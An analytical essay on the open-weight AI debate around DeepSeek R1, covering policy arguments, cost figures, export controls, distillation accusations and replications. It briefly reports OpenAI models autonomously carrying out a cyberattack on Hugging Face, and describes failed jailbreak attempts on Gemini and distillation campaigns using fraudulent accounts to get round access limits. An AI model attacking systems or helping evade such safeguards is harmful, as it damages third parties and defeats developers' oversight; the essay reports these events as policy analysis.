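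The first half of this argument is about methods and has little bearing on weights. DeepSeek did not have o1's weights, and R1 gives no reason to think OpenAI could have published them without losing anything. Even when a rival rediscovers a method within months, its owner has had a lead for that time.

Ball thought that models like o1 and R1 could not yet do anything truly dangerous, such as carrying out large autonomous cyberattacks, and that the benefits of open weights outweighed the risks "until and unless" such abilities appeared. This is close to the threshold camp's position, but Seger and colleagues wanted tests before each release, whereas Ball would wait for the abilities to appear. Waiting leaves time to react if they first appear in a closed model, but if they first appear in an open one, at least one dangerous model can no longer be recalled.

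Others went further than Ball and thought R1 had put frontier models within almost anyone's reach. Patrick McKenzie, a writer on software and finance, reasoned that if building one took about 100 engineers and tens of millions of dollars, ten thousand companies could start planning to do it right away. Mowshowitz replied that at least 9,900 of them shouldn't try. He argued that Meta had spent far more than DeepSeek, with more people and chips, and had produced a worse model. He took R1 as evidence that one more company, and an unusually good one, could build a frontier model.

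The Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group in the safety community, reached a conclusion that sounds like Ball's. It wrote in its newsletter that China would have very capable models and that "any strategy for AI safety will have to accommodate that fact". Dan Hendrycks, its director, posted that China had "roughly caught up" and that any strategy depending on a lasting American lead was fragile. Mowshowitz, who quoted the post, disputed "roughly caught up" but accepted the rest.

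Neither the newsletter nor Hendrycks's post argued for open release. The newsletter also described a report by Google's threat intelligence group on government-backed hackers from more than 20 countries who had used Gemini, Google's model, mostly as a research assistant. The publicly available jailbreaks they tried failed, and Google closed accounts linked to misuse, which no company can do to someone running R1 at home. The Center for AI Safety therefore thought both that America could not count on its lead and that open weights made misuse impossible to trace. These claims are compatible, though people often treated the first as refuting the second.

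Hendrycks's point rules out a safety plan in which one careful American developer gets far ahead and then uses its lead to do safety work before anyone can catch up. Bengio's worry also rests on how short the lead is. If caution depends on a comfortable lead, and the lead is short, the caution has to come from something else, such as regulation or an agreement with China.

The sociologist Zeynep Tufekci, who also writes from outside the safety community, went much further in a New York Times column, *The dangerous AI nonsense that Trump and Biden fell for*. Tufekci argued that nobody could ever have contained the spread of AI, and that the industry had convinced Washington otherwise in order to hold back competitors. The column contrasts AI with nuclear weapons, whose spread governments could limit because the bomb took enriched uranium and a small number of specialists. The core idea behind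 modern AI goes back to the 1940s, the data and expertise are all over the world, and some models fit on a USB stick. Tufekci wanted governments to harden computer networks and pay more attention to what companies and states could do with the AI they already had. Tufekci thought waiting for a future AGI was a distraction, since AI was already good enough to be widely useful.

The column conflates two ways an ability can spread. Rivals can train their own model, which Tufekci agrees is very expensive, or they can copy a finished one. The USB stick is an example of copying, which is possible only if the developer has released the weights or someone has stolen them. The ease of copying is therefore a reason to think that release matters a great deal.

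Tufekci's advice to harden networks is stronger than the argument for it. Hardening makes sense even if there is only a fair chance that containment will fail, and few people in the safety community would object. Mowshowitz put better cybersecurity near the top of the list of things to do. The disagreement is over whether such defences would be enough against much more capable models.

One safety-minded reader reached a position close to Tufekci's. *Open-Source AI Undermines Traditional AI Safety Approach*, a post on LessWrong, a forum popular with the safety community, describes the usual approach as "alignment + access control", in which a few regulated companies build the best systems, give them good goals and guard them. The post treats R1 as the end of that approach. It argues that open release can no longer be stopped and that leaving so much power with a few closed companies would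 be dangerous anyway, so it is safer to spread AI widely and let competing powers balance one another.

The same post proposes that platforms refuse high-risk models and that regulators enforce a global ban on any that get out. It singles out biology, because releasing a virus is far cheaper than vaccinating everyone, and proposes removing the relevant knowledge from open models. These proposals are hard to reconcile with calling open release "unstoppable". If regulators can enforce a worldwide ban on the dangerous models, they can stop open release where it matters most, and if they can't, the plan doesn't address the risk its author worries about most.

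### Cooperation and tiered release

In *DeepSeek Points Toward U.S.-China Cooperation, Not a Race* (2025), Simon Goldstein, a philosopher who used to work at the Center for AI Safety, and Peter Salib, a law professor, addressed the many Americans who had concluded from R1 that their country must race harder. They imagined a ten-mile footrace in which the winner gets $50 million and the loser is shot in the head. A runner with a 9.5-mile head start might reasonably run, but two runners starting side by side would do much better to call the race off.

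A small calculation shows why the size of the lead matters. Suppose, purely for illustration, that winning is worth 10, losing costs 100 and a truce is worth 0. If a country's chance of winning is *p*, racing is worth

*10p − 100(1 − p)*

which is positive only when *p* is above 10/11, or about 91%. A country that thinks it is years ahead may believe its chances are that good. If it has just watched a rival match its second-best model, it should be less sure. Goldstein and Salib were not certain that China had caught up, since OpenAI had already announced o3, but they argued that the closer the two countries were, the stronger the case for a truce.

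Goldstein and Salib responded at length to the objection that a footrace has a fixed prize, while a lead in AI might become more valuable the larger it gets, especially once AI systems help to build their successors. They accepted this but replied that two countries gain least from extra effort when they are nearly tied, because the first steps ahead are worth little and the rival can match them. This reply seems weaker than the rest of the article, because if small leads grow into decisive ones, a country has a strong reason to take the first steps even though they bring little immediate benefit.

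Goldstein and Salib proposed a joint laboratory with an American and a Chinese chief executive, equal control and equal shares of the revenue. Each government would need to be confident that the other had nothing better in secret. They thought this was feasible because the most powerful systems would need large and conspicuous facilities, and they cited the inspections under New START, the nuclear arms treaty between America and Russia. The proposal is fairly compatible with Bengio's warning, since he predicted what rivals would do in a close race and Goldstein and Salib argued that doing so would be against the rivals' own interests. However, a joint laboratory at the frontier would not stop a private company from publishing the weights of a slightly weaker model.

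In *Beyond the Binary* (2025), Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, members of the threshold camp at the Brussels think tank Centre for Future Generations, complained that one company could judge a model too dangerous to release while another published something similar with hardly any testing. In 2025 Anthropic warned that its closed model Claude Opus 4 might carry a high risk of helping with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. DeepSeek's May 2025 update of R1, which anyone could download, scored higher than Opus 4 on combined capability tests that July. Özcan and colleagues call the two models functionally similar, which goes too far, since a general test score does not measure help with weapons. But they were right on their main point, that nobody had a common standard for comparing the two.

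Under their proposal, government safety institutes and specialists in fields such as biosecurity would agree on danger thresholds and how to test for them. Most models would pass and stay open to everyone. If a model exceeded a threshold but had clear scientific value, only vetted researchers could download it, much as UK Biobank and other medical databases restrict who may use their records. Others could work with the model in a sandbox, a controlled environment where they could not obtain the weights. Özcan and colleagues accepted that some future models might not qualify for any form of release.

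A shorter article by Özcan and colleagues, *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, used OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss as an example of what goes wrong without agreed thresholds. OpenAI delayed the release in July 2025, fine-tuned the model to perform malicious tasks, and published the weights after concluding that it was not substantially more dangerous than existing models. The article objected that this standard shifts with each release. If every developer compares its model only with those already available, each release makes the next one easier to justify, and a long series of small increases in risk can lead to a very dangerous model. NTIA's idea of marginal risk has the same weakness if regulators apply it one release at a time.

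Tiered release has practical problems too. Weights given only to vetted researchers can leak, as those of Meta's first LLaMA model did. The standards also have to apply in every country with a capable developer, and governments had made little progress toward this. At the Paris summit of February 2025, 64 signatories backed a statement that endorsed open-source AI for the public but did not address the most advanced models. Neither the United States nor Britain signed it.

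### Does it follow that withholding is pointless?

A common argument in early 2025 was that there was no point in withholding one's own models because others would release such models anyway. That conclusion may be false even if the premise is true.

How much an American developer reduces the chance of a public copy by withholding its weights depends on how many other developers might release an equivalent model and whether they decide independently. Suppose, again only for illustration, that three foreign developers could each publish such a model within a year, and that each independently has a probability of one half of doing so. The chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.5³, or 0.875, so the American developer's decision to withhold only reduces the chance of a public copy that year from 1 to 0.875. The chance would fall to 0.5 if there were only one such rival, or if all three obeyed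 one government and so released or withheld together. Several of the strongest open-weight developers are Chinese companies under the same authorities, so treating their decisions as independent could be badly wrong.

The timing of a release matters even if somebody is certain to publish an equivalent model eventually. A delay of several months gives software companies time to fix weaknesses that a closed model has found, and Helen Toner, a policy researcher, has since argued for using such "adaptation buffers" deliberately. The benefit of a delay depends on the ability in question. A few extra months could help public safety a lot if the model finds flaws in hospital software, but not at all if it is just better at writing poetry.

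The argument is also somewhat circular. If each developer releases because it expects the others to, the expectation comes true, and all of them can say afterwards that holding back would have been useless. Tiered release and international agreements are both meant to change what developers expect of one another. They may well fail, but R1 doesn't show that they must.

Even if opponents of open release are right that a model would be dangerous in everyone's hands, it does not follow that an American ban would keep it from spreading. If an equally capable Chinese model came out a month later, American users would have lost the benefits of the banned model in exchange for one month of safety. Both sides therefore need to estimate how likely a foreign release is and how soon it would come.

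### How far R1 should have changed anyone's mind

Both camps said that R1 supported them. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising beliefs in the light of evidence, gives a way to check. Take the odds between two hypotheses before the event and multiply them by the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the event if the first hypothesis is true divided by its probability if the second is true:

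*odds after = odds before × P(event | first) / P(event | second)*

Opponents of open release believe it does more harm than good, and advocates believe the opposite. Before January 2025, both camps might have given a probability of 0.5 (an illustrative number) to somebody publishing a model like R1 by that month. The likelihood ratio would then be 0.5 / 0.5 = 1, so R1's publication would not change the odds between the two views. That seems roughly right for the mere existence of R1, because a company in Hangzhou can train and publish a good model whether or not open release does more good than harm.

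The result is very different if the two hypotheses are that closed American developers had a long lead and that they had a short one. Suppose that R1 had a probability of 0.1 if the lead was long and 0.6 if it was short, a ratio of 6 in favour of the short lead. People who agree on these probabilities can still disagree afterwards if they started with different odds. Someone who began with even odds ends up at 6 to 1 for the short lead, a probability of about 86%. Someone who began at 9 to 1 for a long lead moves to 9 to 6, and still thinks a long lead more likely, at 60%.

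So people learned a good deal from R1 about the length of the lead, but much less about the harm of open release. To judge the harm, they also needed to know things like how R1 behaved in safety tests and what people did with it.

This exercise is weak because people can pick the 0.1 and the 0.6 after the event, though the few written forecasts help with this problem. R1 should also have been less surprising by January to someone who had followed DeepSeek's November preview and V3, since they should have given it a high probability under either hypothesis. Mowshowitz made this point, writing that V3 was the main reason to revise one's views of the American lead and that R1 added less.

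Mowshowitz also raised an awkward question about Mowshowitz's own position. The lead had turned out shorter than expected and the existing plan looked less likely to work, yet the recommendations were nearly the same as before: make large developers report what they are training, improve security, support the government safety institutes, and talk to China. "This should make you suspicious!", Mowshowitz told readers, and offered four reasons for keeping the plan anyway:

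- R1 changed how urgent the problem was, but not where AI development was heading, and Mowshowitz's view already took account of models like it.
- The measures on the list were modest ones that did little harm, chosen because a government might actually adopt them.
- The most important of them was to gather more information, which looks much the same whether the danger is near or far.
- R1 was a reason to do more, but more was politically impossible, especially under the new Trump administration.

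The second and third reasons are good. It can be right to keep a plan after learning something important, if the plan is still the best option. The first is harder to assess, because anybody can say after an event that they had already allowed for it. In the fourth, Mowshowitz concedes that the evidence pointed towards a different plan, which he left out because nobody in power would adopt it.

The release probably should have shifted more attention to measures that help even if containing the technology fails, such as the network hardening Tufekci called for. Those measures become more valuable by comparison if containment is less likely to work. Mowshowitz mentioned cybersecurity but wrote little about how society might live with capable open models, apart from doubting that it could.

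The other side may also have read R1 to fit views it already held. Ball opposed a ban on frontier open release both before and after R1. Tufekci read R1 as proof that containment was never possible, which is a lot to conclude from one model. Among these writers, Mowshowitz was the one who said openly that an unchanged plan needed defending.

### What they thought in 2026

The argument intensified again in July 2026 after the release of Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model that came close to the best American models at a much lower price. According to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026), the Trump administration was considering action against open models, including sanctions on Chinese developers that it accused of distilling American models. On 24 July, a group of companies responded with an open letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*,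 which Microsoft published. Signatories included Nvidia, Meta, Amazon and Hugging Face. Google and OpenAI, which both sell closed models, signed later.

The signatories repeated the advocates' points about access, competition and customers' control over their own data. They conceded that developers cannot control weights once they are released and that modified copies are hard to trace. But they argued that attackers will use advanced AI anyway, so defenders need models of comparable ability. They added that closed models can fail in ways outsiders cannot see, while many people can examine an open model and find its flaws, as programmers do with open-source software.

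Dario Amodei replied for Anthropic on 27 July that the company had never advocated a ban on open weights and that open models without dangerous abilities were "a public good". He argued that stopping American businesses from using Chinese models would not stop terrorists from using them. He wanted mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed, alongside controls on chips and on large-scale distillation. This puts him in the threshold camp, and his proposal has that camp's usual difficulty. The tests would have to be global, so Beijing would have to agree to them. Amodei thought it might, because biological weapons threaten China too.

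The two documents differ most on whether wide access helps defenders more than attackers. The signatories argued from cybersecurity, where a defender who finds a flaw first can fix it. Amodei countered with biology, where a capable model might help somebody quickly turn a virus into a weapon using ordinary materials, while making and distributing a vaccine takes years even when everything goes well. Neither example settles the general question, and the answer may differ between the two fields. If so, a model could be safe to release in one field and unsafe in the other, which favours testing each ability separately over a single rule for all open weights.

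In *AI #179 Part 2* (2026), Mowshowitz dismissed the letter as a collection of platitudes from companies that profit when AI models are cheap. Nvidia, for example, sells more chips if it doesn't matter whose model runs on them. Mowshowitz also rejected the comparison with open-source software, because many of that software's safety benefits do not carry over to open weights. Programmers can find mistakes in a program by reading its code, but nobody can read a model's billions of weights that way. Researchers can examine the inside of a model without its developer putting the weights online.

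Mowshowitz still believed that frontier open weights are unsafe and that nothing can fix that, but wrote that the level of ability at which open models become dangerous "has proven higher than I expected". That is a concession to people who had said in 2025 that models like R1 were safe to publish. Mowshowitz still expected open models to reach that level soon, probably matching the hacking ability of Anthropic's closed Claude Mythos within a year. Society would then have to fix enough of its software in time or put up with the damage.

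Mowshowitz also answered people who think open release is inevitable. He argued that if dangerous models circulate freely, governments will try to watch everyone who might run one, which could lead to far more surveillance than a rule against publishing the weights would have required. Advocates usually present open weights as a protection against concentrated power, so this objection challenges their main argument, though it applies only if models become that dangerous.

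Ball had joined OpenAI by then. Interconnects' *Kimi K3*, a newsletter article, says Ball still personally supports open models, and quotes a post in which Ball called them "inherently decelerationist". The article connects this to the threat that cheap open models pose to the income closed developers use to pay for data centres. The LessWrong post had suggested the same thing in 2025. If this is right, open release could spread AI to more people while slowing progress at the frontier, and someone who fears both would have to decide which is worse. OpenAI would lose from such competition, which is a reason for some caution about Ball's claim.

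Ball also thought that the facts had changed since the fight over California's SB 1047, and that many of the risks the bill was meant to address were now "manifestly happening in the real world". Ball was writing shortly after an autonomous cyberattack on Hugging Face. The company announced on 16 July that it had detected the attack, and OpenAI revealed days later that its own models had carried it out (Hiscott and Hendrycks, *AISN #78*, 2026). On 28 July, 1,324 employees of frontier AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier*, a letter calling for control over the speed of AI development (Willison, 2026).

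The models that attacked Hugging Face belonged to a closed developer, so the incident is not evidence that open release causes harm. But it is relevant to the condition Ball set in January 2025, which used large autonomous cyberattacks as the example of an ability that might make the risks of open weights outweigh their benefits. Closed models had now begun to show that ability, and open models were not far behind, since Clark (2026) reported that month in *Import AI 465* that Britain's AI Security Institute had found the gap in hacking ability between the two shrinking during the year.

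## Whether withholding American weights could have prevented R1

OpenAI withheld o1's weights, training method and chains of thought, yet DeepSeek published a comparable model about four months after the o1 preview. This is close to a natural experiment, but it has no control group, so nobody knows how soon DeepSeek would have finished if OpenAI had published everything. Meta, another American developer, had also been releasing the weights of strong models since 2023, so R1 might have depended on American weights even though DeepSeek didn't have OpenAI's.

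Withholding American weights could have prevented R1 only if it had kept DeepSeek from getting something it needed. DeepSeek needed the knowledge that the method works, published research, engineers, a strong base model and chips. If its accusers are right, it also used the outputs of American models.

### Ideas and engineers

OpenAI showed every competitor, by selling o1-preview, that training a model to reason at length makes it much better at mathematics and programming. A company that knows an approach works can commit far more people and chips to it, even if it has to work out the details itself. OpenAI could have kept this secret only by not selling o1. DeepSeek may not have needed the information anyway, because its researchers had published GRPO early in 2024.

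Much of the rest had already been published. *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes a transformer, a design that Google researchers published in 2017. The model uses a "mixture of experts", also a published idea, in which each token passes through only a few of the model's many sub-networks. OpenAI published PPO, the algorithm that GRPO simplifies. DeepSeek added ideas of its own, such as a way to compress the record of earlier tokens that a model keeps in memory while it writes. DeepSeek didn't need anyone's weights to use the published methods, and American companies can't withdraw those methods, though they can stop publishing new ones.

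The R1 paper names 18 core contributors and credits two of them, Peiyi Wang and Daya Guo, with showing that rewards for correct answers are enough to produce long chains of thought. Amodei, in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, called DeepSeek's staff "very talented engineers". People can learn to develop models by experimenting with open ones, so American weights may have helped train some of these engineers. But by 2024 they could have learned on Chinese open models too.

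### The base model and Meta's Llama

DeepSeek trained V3-Base from scratch, and anyone who downloads it can see from its architecture that it is not a fine-tuned Llama. V3 uses only a small fraction of its weights for each token, while Meta's largest model, Llama 3.1 405B, uses all of its weights. In DeepSeek's own tests, V3-Base was the strongest open base model then available, especially in mathematics and code, so Llama would have been a worse starting point.

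NTIA had worried that Chinese developers would build on American weights. DeepSeek did so in this release, but only for two of the six small models, which started from Llama. If Meta had withheld Llama's weights, those two would not exist, but R1 and the four small models built on Qwen would still exist. Users who wanted a small reasoning model would have lost little.

### What the cost figures cover

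A model that is cheap to train is hard to prevent, so arguments about R1's origins quickly turned into arguments about its cost. News stories put that cost at about $6 million in January 2025 and about $300,000 that September. Both figures come from DeepSeek's papers, and neither covers the full cost of developing R1.

The larger figure is for V3. DeepSeek used 2.664 million H800 chip-hours for the main training, 119,000 to extend the length of text the model can handle, and 5,000 for fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. At an assumed rental price of $2 per chip-hour, the total of 2.788 million comes to $5.576 million. The company ran 2,048 of these chips for just under two months. Its report says the figure excludes earlier research and trial runs.

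DeepSeek first gave a training cost for R1 in the *Nature* version of its paper, as CTV News' *China’s DeepSeek says its hit AI model cost just US$294,000 to train* reported. Training took about 198 hours on 512 H800s for R1-Zero and about 80 hours on the same chips for R1. Generating the fine-tuning data took another 5,000 chip-hours. The total is 147,000 chip-hours, or $294,000 at the same rental rate, about 5% of the figure for V3. Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* put $300,000 in its subheading but explained that this came on top of V3's $6 million.

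| Figure | What it covers | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| $5.576 million | V3's final training run | Earlier research, trial runs, salaries |
| $294,000 | Training R1-Zero and R1 from V3-Base, and generating data | V3 itself, trial runs on a smaller model, salaries |
| About $1 billion | 50,000 Nvidia chips that DeepSeek reportedly had | Salaries, electricity |

The last figure is Amodei's estimate, based on reports that he could not confirm. If it is right, V3's final run used about 4% of DeepSeek's chips. The company presumably used many of the others for the experiments that the $5.576 million does not cover.

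*Olmo 3* (2025), a report on a much smaller open model, gives an idea of how quickly the cost of such experiments adds up. Its developers chose one setting, the learning rate, for one stage of fine-tuning by testing four values, each on 256 chips for 36 hours. That took 36,864 chip-hours, or about $74,000 at $2 an hour, a quarter of the cost DeepSeek reported for R1.

Some people suspected that DeepSeek had understated how much computing it used to train V3. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) checked the figure by putting the model's size and the reported amount of training text into standard formulas, which predicted about 2.5 million chip-hours, compared with the 2.8 million DeepSeek reported. DeepSeek's numbers are therefore consistent with each other, but they could still be false, because outsiders can verify the model's size but not how much text DeepSeek trained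 it on.

The R1 figure strengthens Mowshowitz's argument about open base models, since Claude's estimate of $2–3 million was seven to ten times too high. DeepSeek had also published V3-Base, which gave everyone the strong base model that this training requires.

### Whether V3 was unusually cheap

Many people took $5.576 million as a sign that DeepSeek had found a radically cheaper way to build AI. Amodei argued that a model about this cheap was due anyway. He guessed that the cost of training a model of a given quality falls by a factor of about 4 each year. Anthropic had trained Claude 3.5 Sonnet 9 to 12 months before he wrote, and DeepSeek had trained V3 in November and December 2024. If *t* is the time between two models in years and *q* is the factor by which the newer one falls short in quality, measured in training cost, the newer one should be cheaper by a factor of

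*4^t × q*

For *t* between 0.75 and 1, the first term is between 2.8 and 4, which is Amodei's "3-4x". He judged V3 worse than the American models by a factor of about 2, meaning an American company could have matched it for half the money. Multiplying 4 by 2 gives 8, so a V3 that cost an eighth as much as Sonnet would have been "on trend".

Amodei said only that Sonnet had cost "a few $10M's". V3 was on trend if Sonnet cost eight times as much, or about $45 million, and ahead of the trend if Sonnet cost more. If Sonnet cost $30 million, V3 was only 5.4 times cheaper and slightly behind the trend. Amodei, who knew the actual cost, wrote that DeepSeek was on trend at best and probably not even that.

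The result depends heavily on the guessed factor of 4 a year. In 2020, Amodei's team had estimated a factor of 1.68 a year. With that number, the expected saving is only about 3 to 3.4 times, and V3 looks impressive even if Sonnet cost $30 million to train. The older estimate is probably too low, since it covers better algorithms but not better hardware or more efficient use of hardware. The factor of 2 for quality is also one company's judgement of a competitor's model, although Amodei thought it was generous to DeepSeek.

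DeepSeek's apparent efficiency also depends on which model V3 is compared with. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) compares it with Llama 3.1 405B, which performed about as well or worse and took 30.84 million GPU hours to train, 11 times as many as V3, on better chips. Meta had released that model only five months before V3, and Amodei's trend would cut the cost by less than half in that time. DeepSeek was therefore far more efficient than Meta, the main American publisher of open weights, and perhaps about as efficient as Anthropic. This is another reason to doubt that DeepSeek owed much to Llama.

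Amodei's trend also gives a rough estimate of how far behind DeepSeek should have been. He guessed that the major American companies had two to three times as many chips. If costs fall by a factor of 4 a year, a company with half the leader's resources can match the leader's model 6 months later, and one with a third can match it after about 9.5 months. Amodei judged V3 to be level with American models 7 to 10 months older. The close match is partly luck, since both inputs are guesses. Still, the model that Pilz, Heim and Brown published in 2023 is hard to reconcile only with a much poorer developer catching up within months, and DeepSeek was probably not much poorer.

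### Chips and export controls

DeepSeek trained V3 and R1 on Nvidia's H800, a version of the H100 with slower links between chips, which Nvidia made to comply with the 2022 American export rules. DeepSeek could have bought H800s legally until October 2023, when the United States banned their export to China. The research firm SemiAnalysis reported that DeepSeek's fleet of 50,000 chips also included H100s and H20s, a weaker chip that was still legal in January 2025. If DeepSeek had any H100s, they must have been smuggled. Nvidia said that DeepSeek's advances complied fully with the export controls.

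Amodei argued in his essay that R1 did not show the controls had failed. He expected AI smarter than almost all humans to need millions of chips and to arrive most likely in 2026 or 2027. In his view, the controls were meant to keep China from getting that many chips, not to keep out a few tens of thousands. A company can hide $1 billion of purchases, but it would struggle to hide $10 billion or $100 billion. Cheaper training would not free China from needing those millions of chips, because companies spend what they save on training better models.

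He also took the mixture of chips as a sign that the controls were working, since otherwise DeepSeek would have bought only H100s. This argument is less convincing, because DeepSeek still had enough good chips to come close to o1, even though the controls evidently made them harder to get.

Brookings' *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* (2025) drew the opposite lesson, that the controls may have sped up Chinese AI. Engineers who can't get more chips have to use the ones they have more efficiently, and once China can make advanced chips itself, it will have both the chips and the efficient methods. The article adds that controlled chips are sold on a thriving black market, and that a Chinese company can rent computing power abroad without owning any chips.

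The V3 report partly supports Brookings. DeepSeek's engineers put a lot of work into making the chips calculate while they exchange data, which matters most when the links between them are slow, as the H800's are. But Brookings is right about acceleration only if DeepSeek got further with fewer chips than it would have with more. DeepSeek's chief executive evidently didn't think so, saying that money had never been the company's problem but "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem". R1 supports the more modest conclusion in *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, that controls cannot completely prevent near-frontier models, and Amodei's position is compatible with that.

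Later reports suggest the controls were leakier than Amodei thought. According to Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China's AI Distillation Campaigns*, a senior American official said in February 2026 that the government believed DeepSeek had trained its latest model on smuggled Blackwell chips, Nvidia's fastest. The article also cites an October 2025 Federal Reserve analysis that put the American share of the world's high-end AI computing at about 74% and China's at 14%. So even if individual companies got around the controls, a large gap remained, whether because of the controls or something else.

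Chips were the input that American policy could most plausibly have denied DeepSeek. If the 2022 rules had covered the H800, DeepSeek would have had to train V3 on other chips. Withholding American weights would not have reduced its chip supply.

### The distillation dispute

Soon after R1 came out, OpenAI began to complain in private that DeepSeek had trained on its models' outputs, according to the Taipei Times (2026). David Sacks, the White House official responsible for AI, spoke publicly of "substantial evidence". According to Just Security, Microsoft's security researchers had seen people allegedly connected with DeepSeek extracting large amounts of data through OpenAI's API in 2024. If the allegation is true, R1 appeared cheap partly because it relied on work that OpenAI had paid for.

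During the *Nature* review, DeepSeek told the referees that R1 had not learned by copying reasoning examples generated by OpenAI's models. In the paper's supplement, Guo and colleagues state that V3-Base's training text came only from ordinary web pages and e-books, with no deliberately added synthetic data. They concede that some of those pages contained many answers written by OpenAI's models, and that V3-Base may have learned from them indirectly.

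Huan Sun, an AI researcher at Ohio State University, told Scientific American that this rebuttal was as convincing as one could expect in any publication. Lewis Tunstall of Hugging Face, who reviewed the paper, could not be completely sure that DeepSeek had used no OpenAI examples, but thought other laboratories' replications showed the method could work without them.

Outputs from American models could have helped more at some stages of R1's training than at others. They could hardly have supplied the reinforcement learning, which used the model's own answers. Copying o1's reasoning would also have been difficult, since OpenAI hid it. The web text used to train V3-Base is a more likely source, but DeepSeek gives V3-Base's knowledge cutoff as July 2024, two months before o1-preview's release, so that text would have contained answers from GPT-4 and similar models, not o1. The general examples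 in R1's fine-tuning are harder to judge, because DeepSeek's reported denial was about reasoning examples. If OpenAI is right that DeepSeek trained on its models' outputs, those outputs may have contributed mostly to R1's general abilities and not to the reasoning that made it famous.

The accusations became much more detailed in February 2026, when OpenAI said in a memo to a U.S. House committee that people using accounts linked to DeepSeek employees had found ways around its access restrictions, such as reaching its models through third-party services that hid where requests came from. Seetharaman and Arámburo, who saw the memo for Reuters, quote OpenAI's complaint of "ongoing efforts to free-ride" on American work.

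Eleven days later, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused three Chinese companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. Anthropic attributed over 13 million of these to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot (the developer of the Kimi models), and over 150,000 to DeepSeek. It said it had traced the DeepSeek accounts to specific researchers.

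DeepSeek's share was less than 1% of the total, but 150,000 good examples could still be useful, since DeepSeek had itself taught small models to reason with 800,000. According to Anthropic, DeepSeek used some of the prompts to have Claude write out the reasoning that might lie behind a finished answer, which is a way to get training examples from a model that hides its reasoning. It used others to have Claude grade answers, so the grades could serve as rewards in reinforcement learning, or rewrite politically sensitive questions to suit Chinese censorship.

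These reports contain little about R1. Anthropic gives no dates for the DeepSeek campaign, and according to the Taipei Times, OpenAI's memo was mainly about the training of R1's successor. Some people in Washington nevertheless treated the matter as settled. In written testimony in April 2026, Yusuf Mahmood told the same House committee that DeepSeek had created R1 through a distillation attack. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD, 2026) took OpenAI's memo as a sign that China relies on distillation to get around the chip controls. Just Security favours sanctions on all three companies but acknowledges that outsiders can't easily measure how much a distillation campaign improves a model.

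Anthropic's account of Chinese progress also changed. In January 2025 Amodei took no position on distillation, accepted DeepSeek's description of its training for the sake of argument, and attributed V3 to falling costs, good engineers and a large stock of chips. In February 2026 Anthropic wrote that the rapid advances of DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax depended "in significant part" on abilities extracted from American models. Both accounts can be true if the companies came to rely more on distillation after R1. But if Amodei's calculation was right, V3's price can be explained without distillation.

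### Why access to outputs is a separate matter

Tighter control of American weights would not have prevented R1, whether or not distillation contributed to it. Distillation uses a model's answers, which anyone with access to the model can collect even if its weights are secure. V3-Base may even have learned from OpenAI's models without anyone at DeepSeek opening an account, because other people had posted the models' answers online. If distillation did contribute to R1, then R1 is evidence that selling access to a closed model, or letting the public use it for free, can pass on some of its abilities. If it did not, DeepSeek reached o1's level by its own work.

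To prevent distillation, developers have to restrict outputs, as OpenAI did with o1's reasoning, or limit who receives them. Anthropic doesn't sell Claude in China, but it found that resellers got around this with large networks of accounts. One network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the distillers' requests with those of ordinary customers. Anthropic has since tightened its checks on new accounts, built systems to recognise suspicious patterns, and started work on making Claude's outputs less useful for training other models. Such measures can burden honest customers, who may have to prove who they are or do without reasoning they want to read.

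Publishing the weights would still make distillation easier. A developer with the weights can generate as many examples as its own chips allow. It can also see the probability the model gives every possible next token, which is more informative for training than the chosen token alone.

OpenAI's decision to withhold o1's weights did delay open-weight access to o1-preview's abilities, by up to four months. If OpenAI had published the weights with the preview in September 2024, everyone, including DeepSeek, would have had a strong reasoning model at once, and DeepSeek could have learned from o1's full chain of thought while still developing R1. But few people claimed that o1 was dangerous enough for a four-month delay to matter much.

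## What other developers did after R1

R1 could have affected other developers in two ways. One is spread, in which groups with fewer resources than DeepSeek use R1's weights and published method to make their own reasoning models. The other is acceleration, in which the leading companies feel threatened and hurry, and new abilities arrive sooner as a result. Many groups published what they had built, so spread is easy to document. It is much harder to establish that R1 caused acceleration, since OpenAI had announced its next models a month before R1 came out.

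### Early replications

Researchers at the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology published the first replication, a small version of R1-Zero, on 25 January 2025, five days after R1's release. *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (Mercer, Spillard and Martin, 2025) reports that they trained a 7-billion-weight mathematics model from Alibaba's Qwen family by reinforcement learning on 8,000 problems. Its score on AIME 2024 doubled from 16.7% to 33.3%. The researchers used PPO, an older algorithm than DeepSeek's GRPO, so GRPO was evidently not essential.

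TinyZero, from the University of California, Berkeley, was even smaller. *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (Zhang, Deng and colleagues, 2025), a survey of the replications, lists it as starting from a Qwen model with 3 billion weights, also trained with PPO. It trained on arithmetic puzzles, such as combining given numbers to reach a target. Its developers reported that the model learned to check its attempts and try others, and that anyone could repeat the run for less than $30. TinyZero is good evidence that the behaviour DeepSeek described was not unique to DeepSeek's model, but it hardly shows that $30 buys a general reasoner, because it trained on little besides these puzzles.

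DeepScaleR, by contrast, built on DeepSeek's weights. Luo, Tan and colleagues took the smallest model that DeepSeek had distilled from R1, with 1.5 billion weights, and gave it further reinforcement learning on about 40,000 competition problems. They estimated that copying DeepSeek's procedure directly would take at least 70,000 hours on Nvidia's A100 chips, even for a model this small. Long answers make the training expensive, so they began with a tight limit on length and raised it in steps. This reduced the training to 3,800 chip-hours, which cost about $4,500. The model's accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 28.8% to 43.1%, slightly above the 40.0% of OpenAI's o1-preview. The two AIME papers of 2024 have 30 problems in total, so the lead over o1-preview is about one problem. DeepSeek's distilled model had already reached two-thirds of the final score before this additional training.

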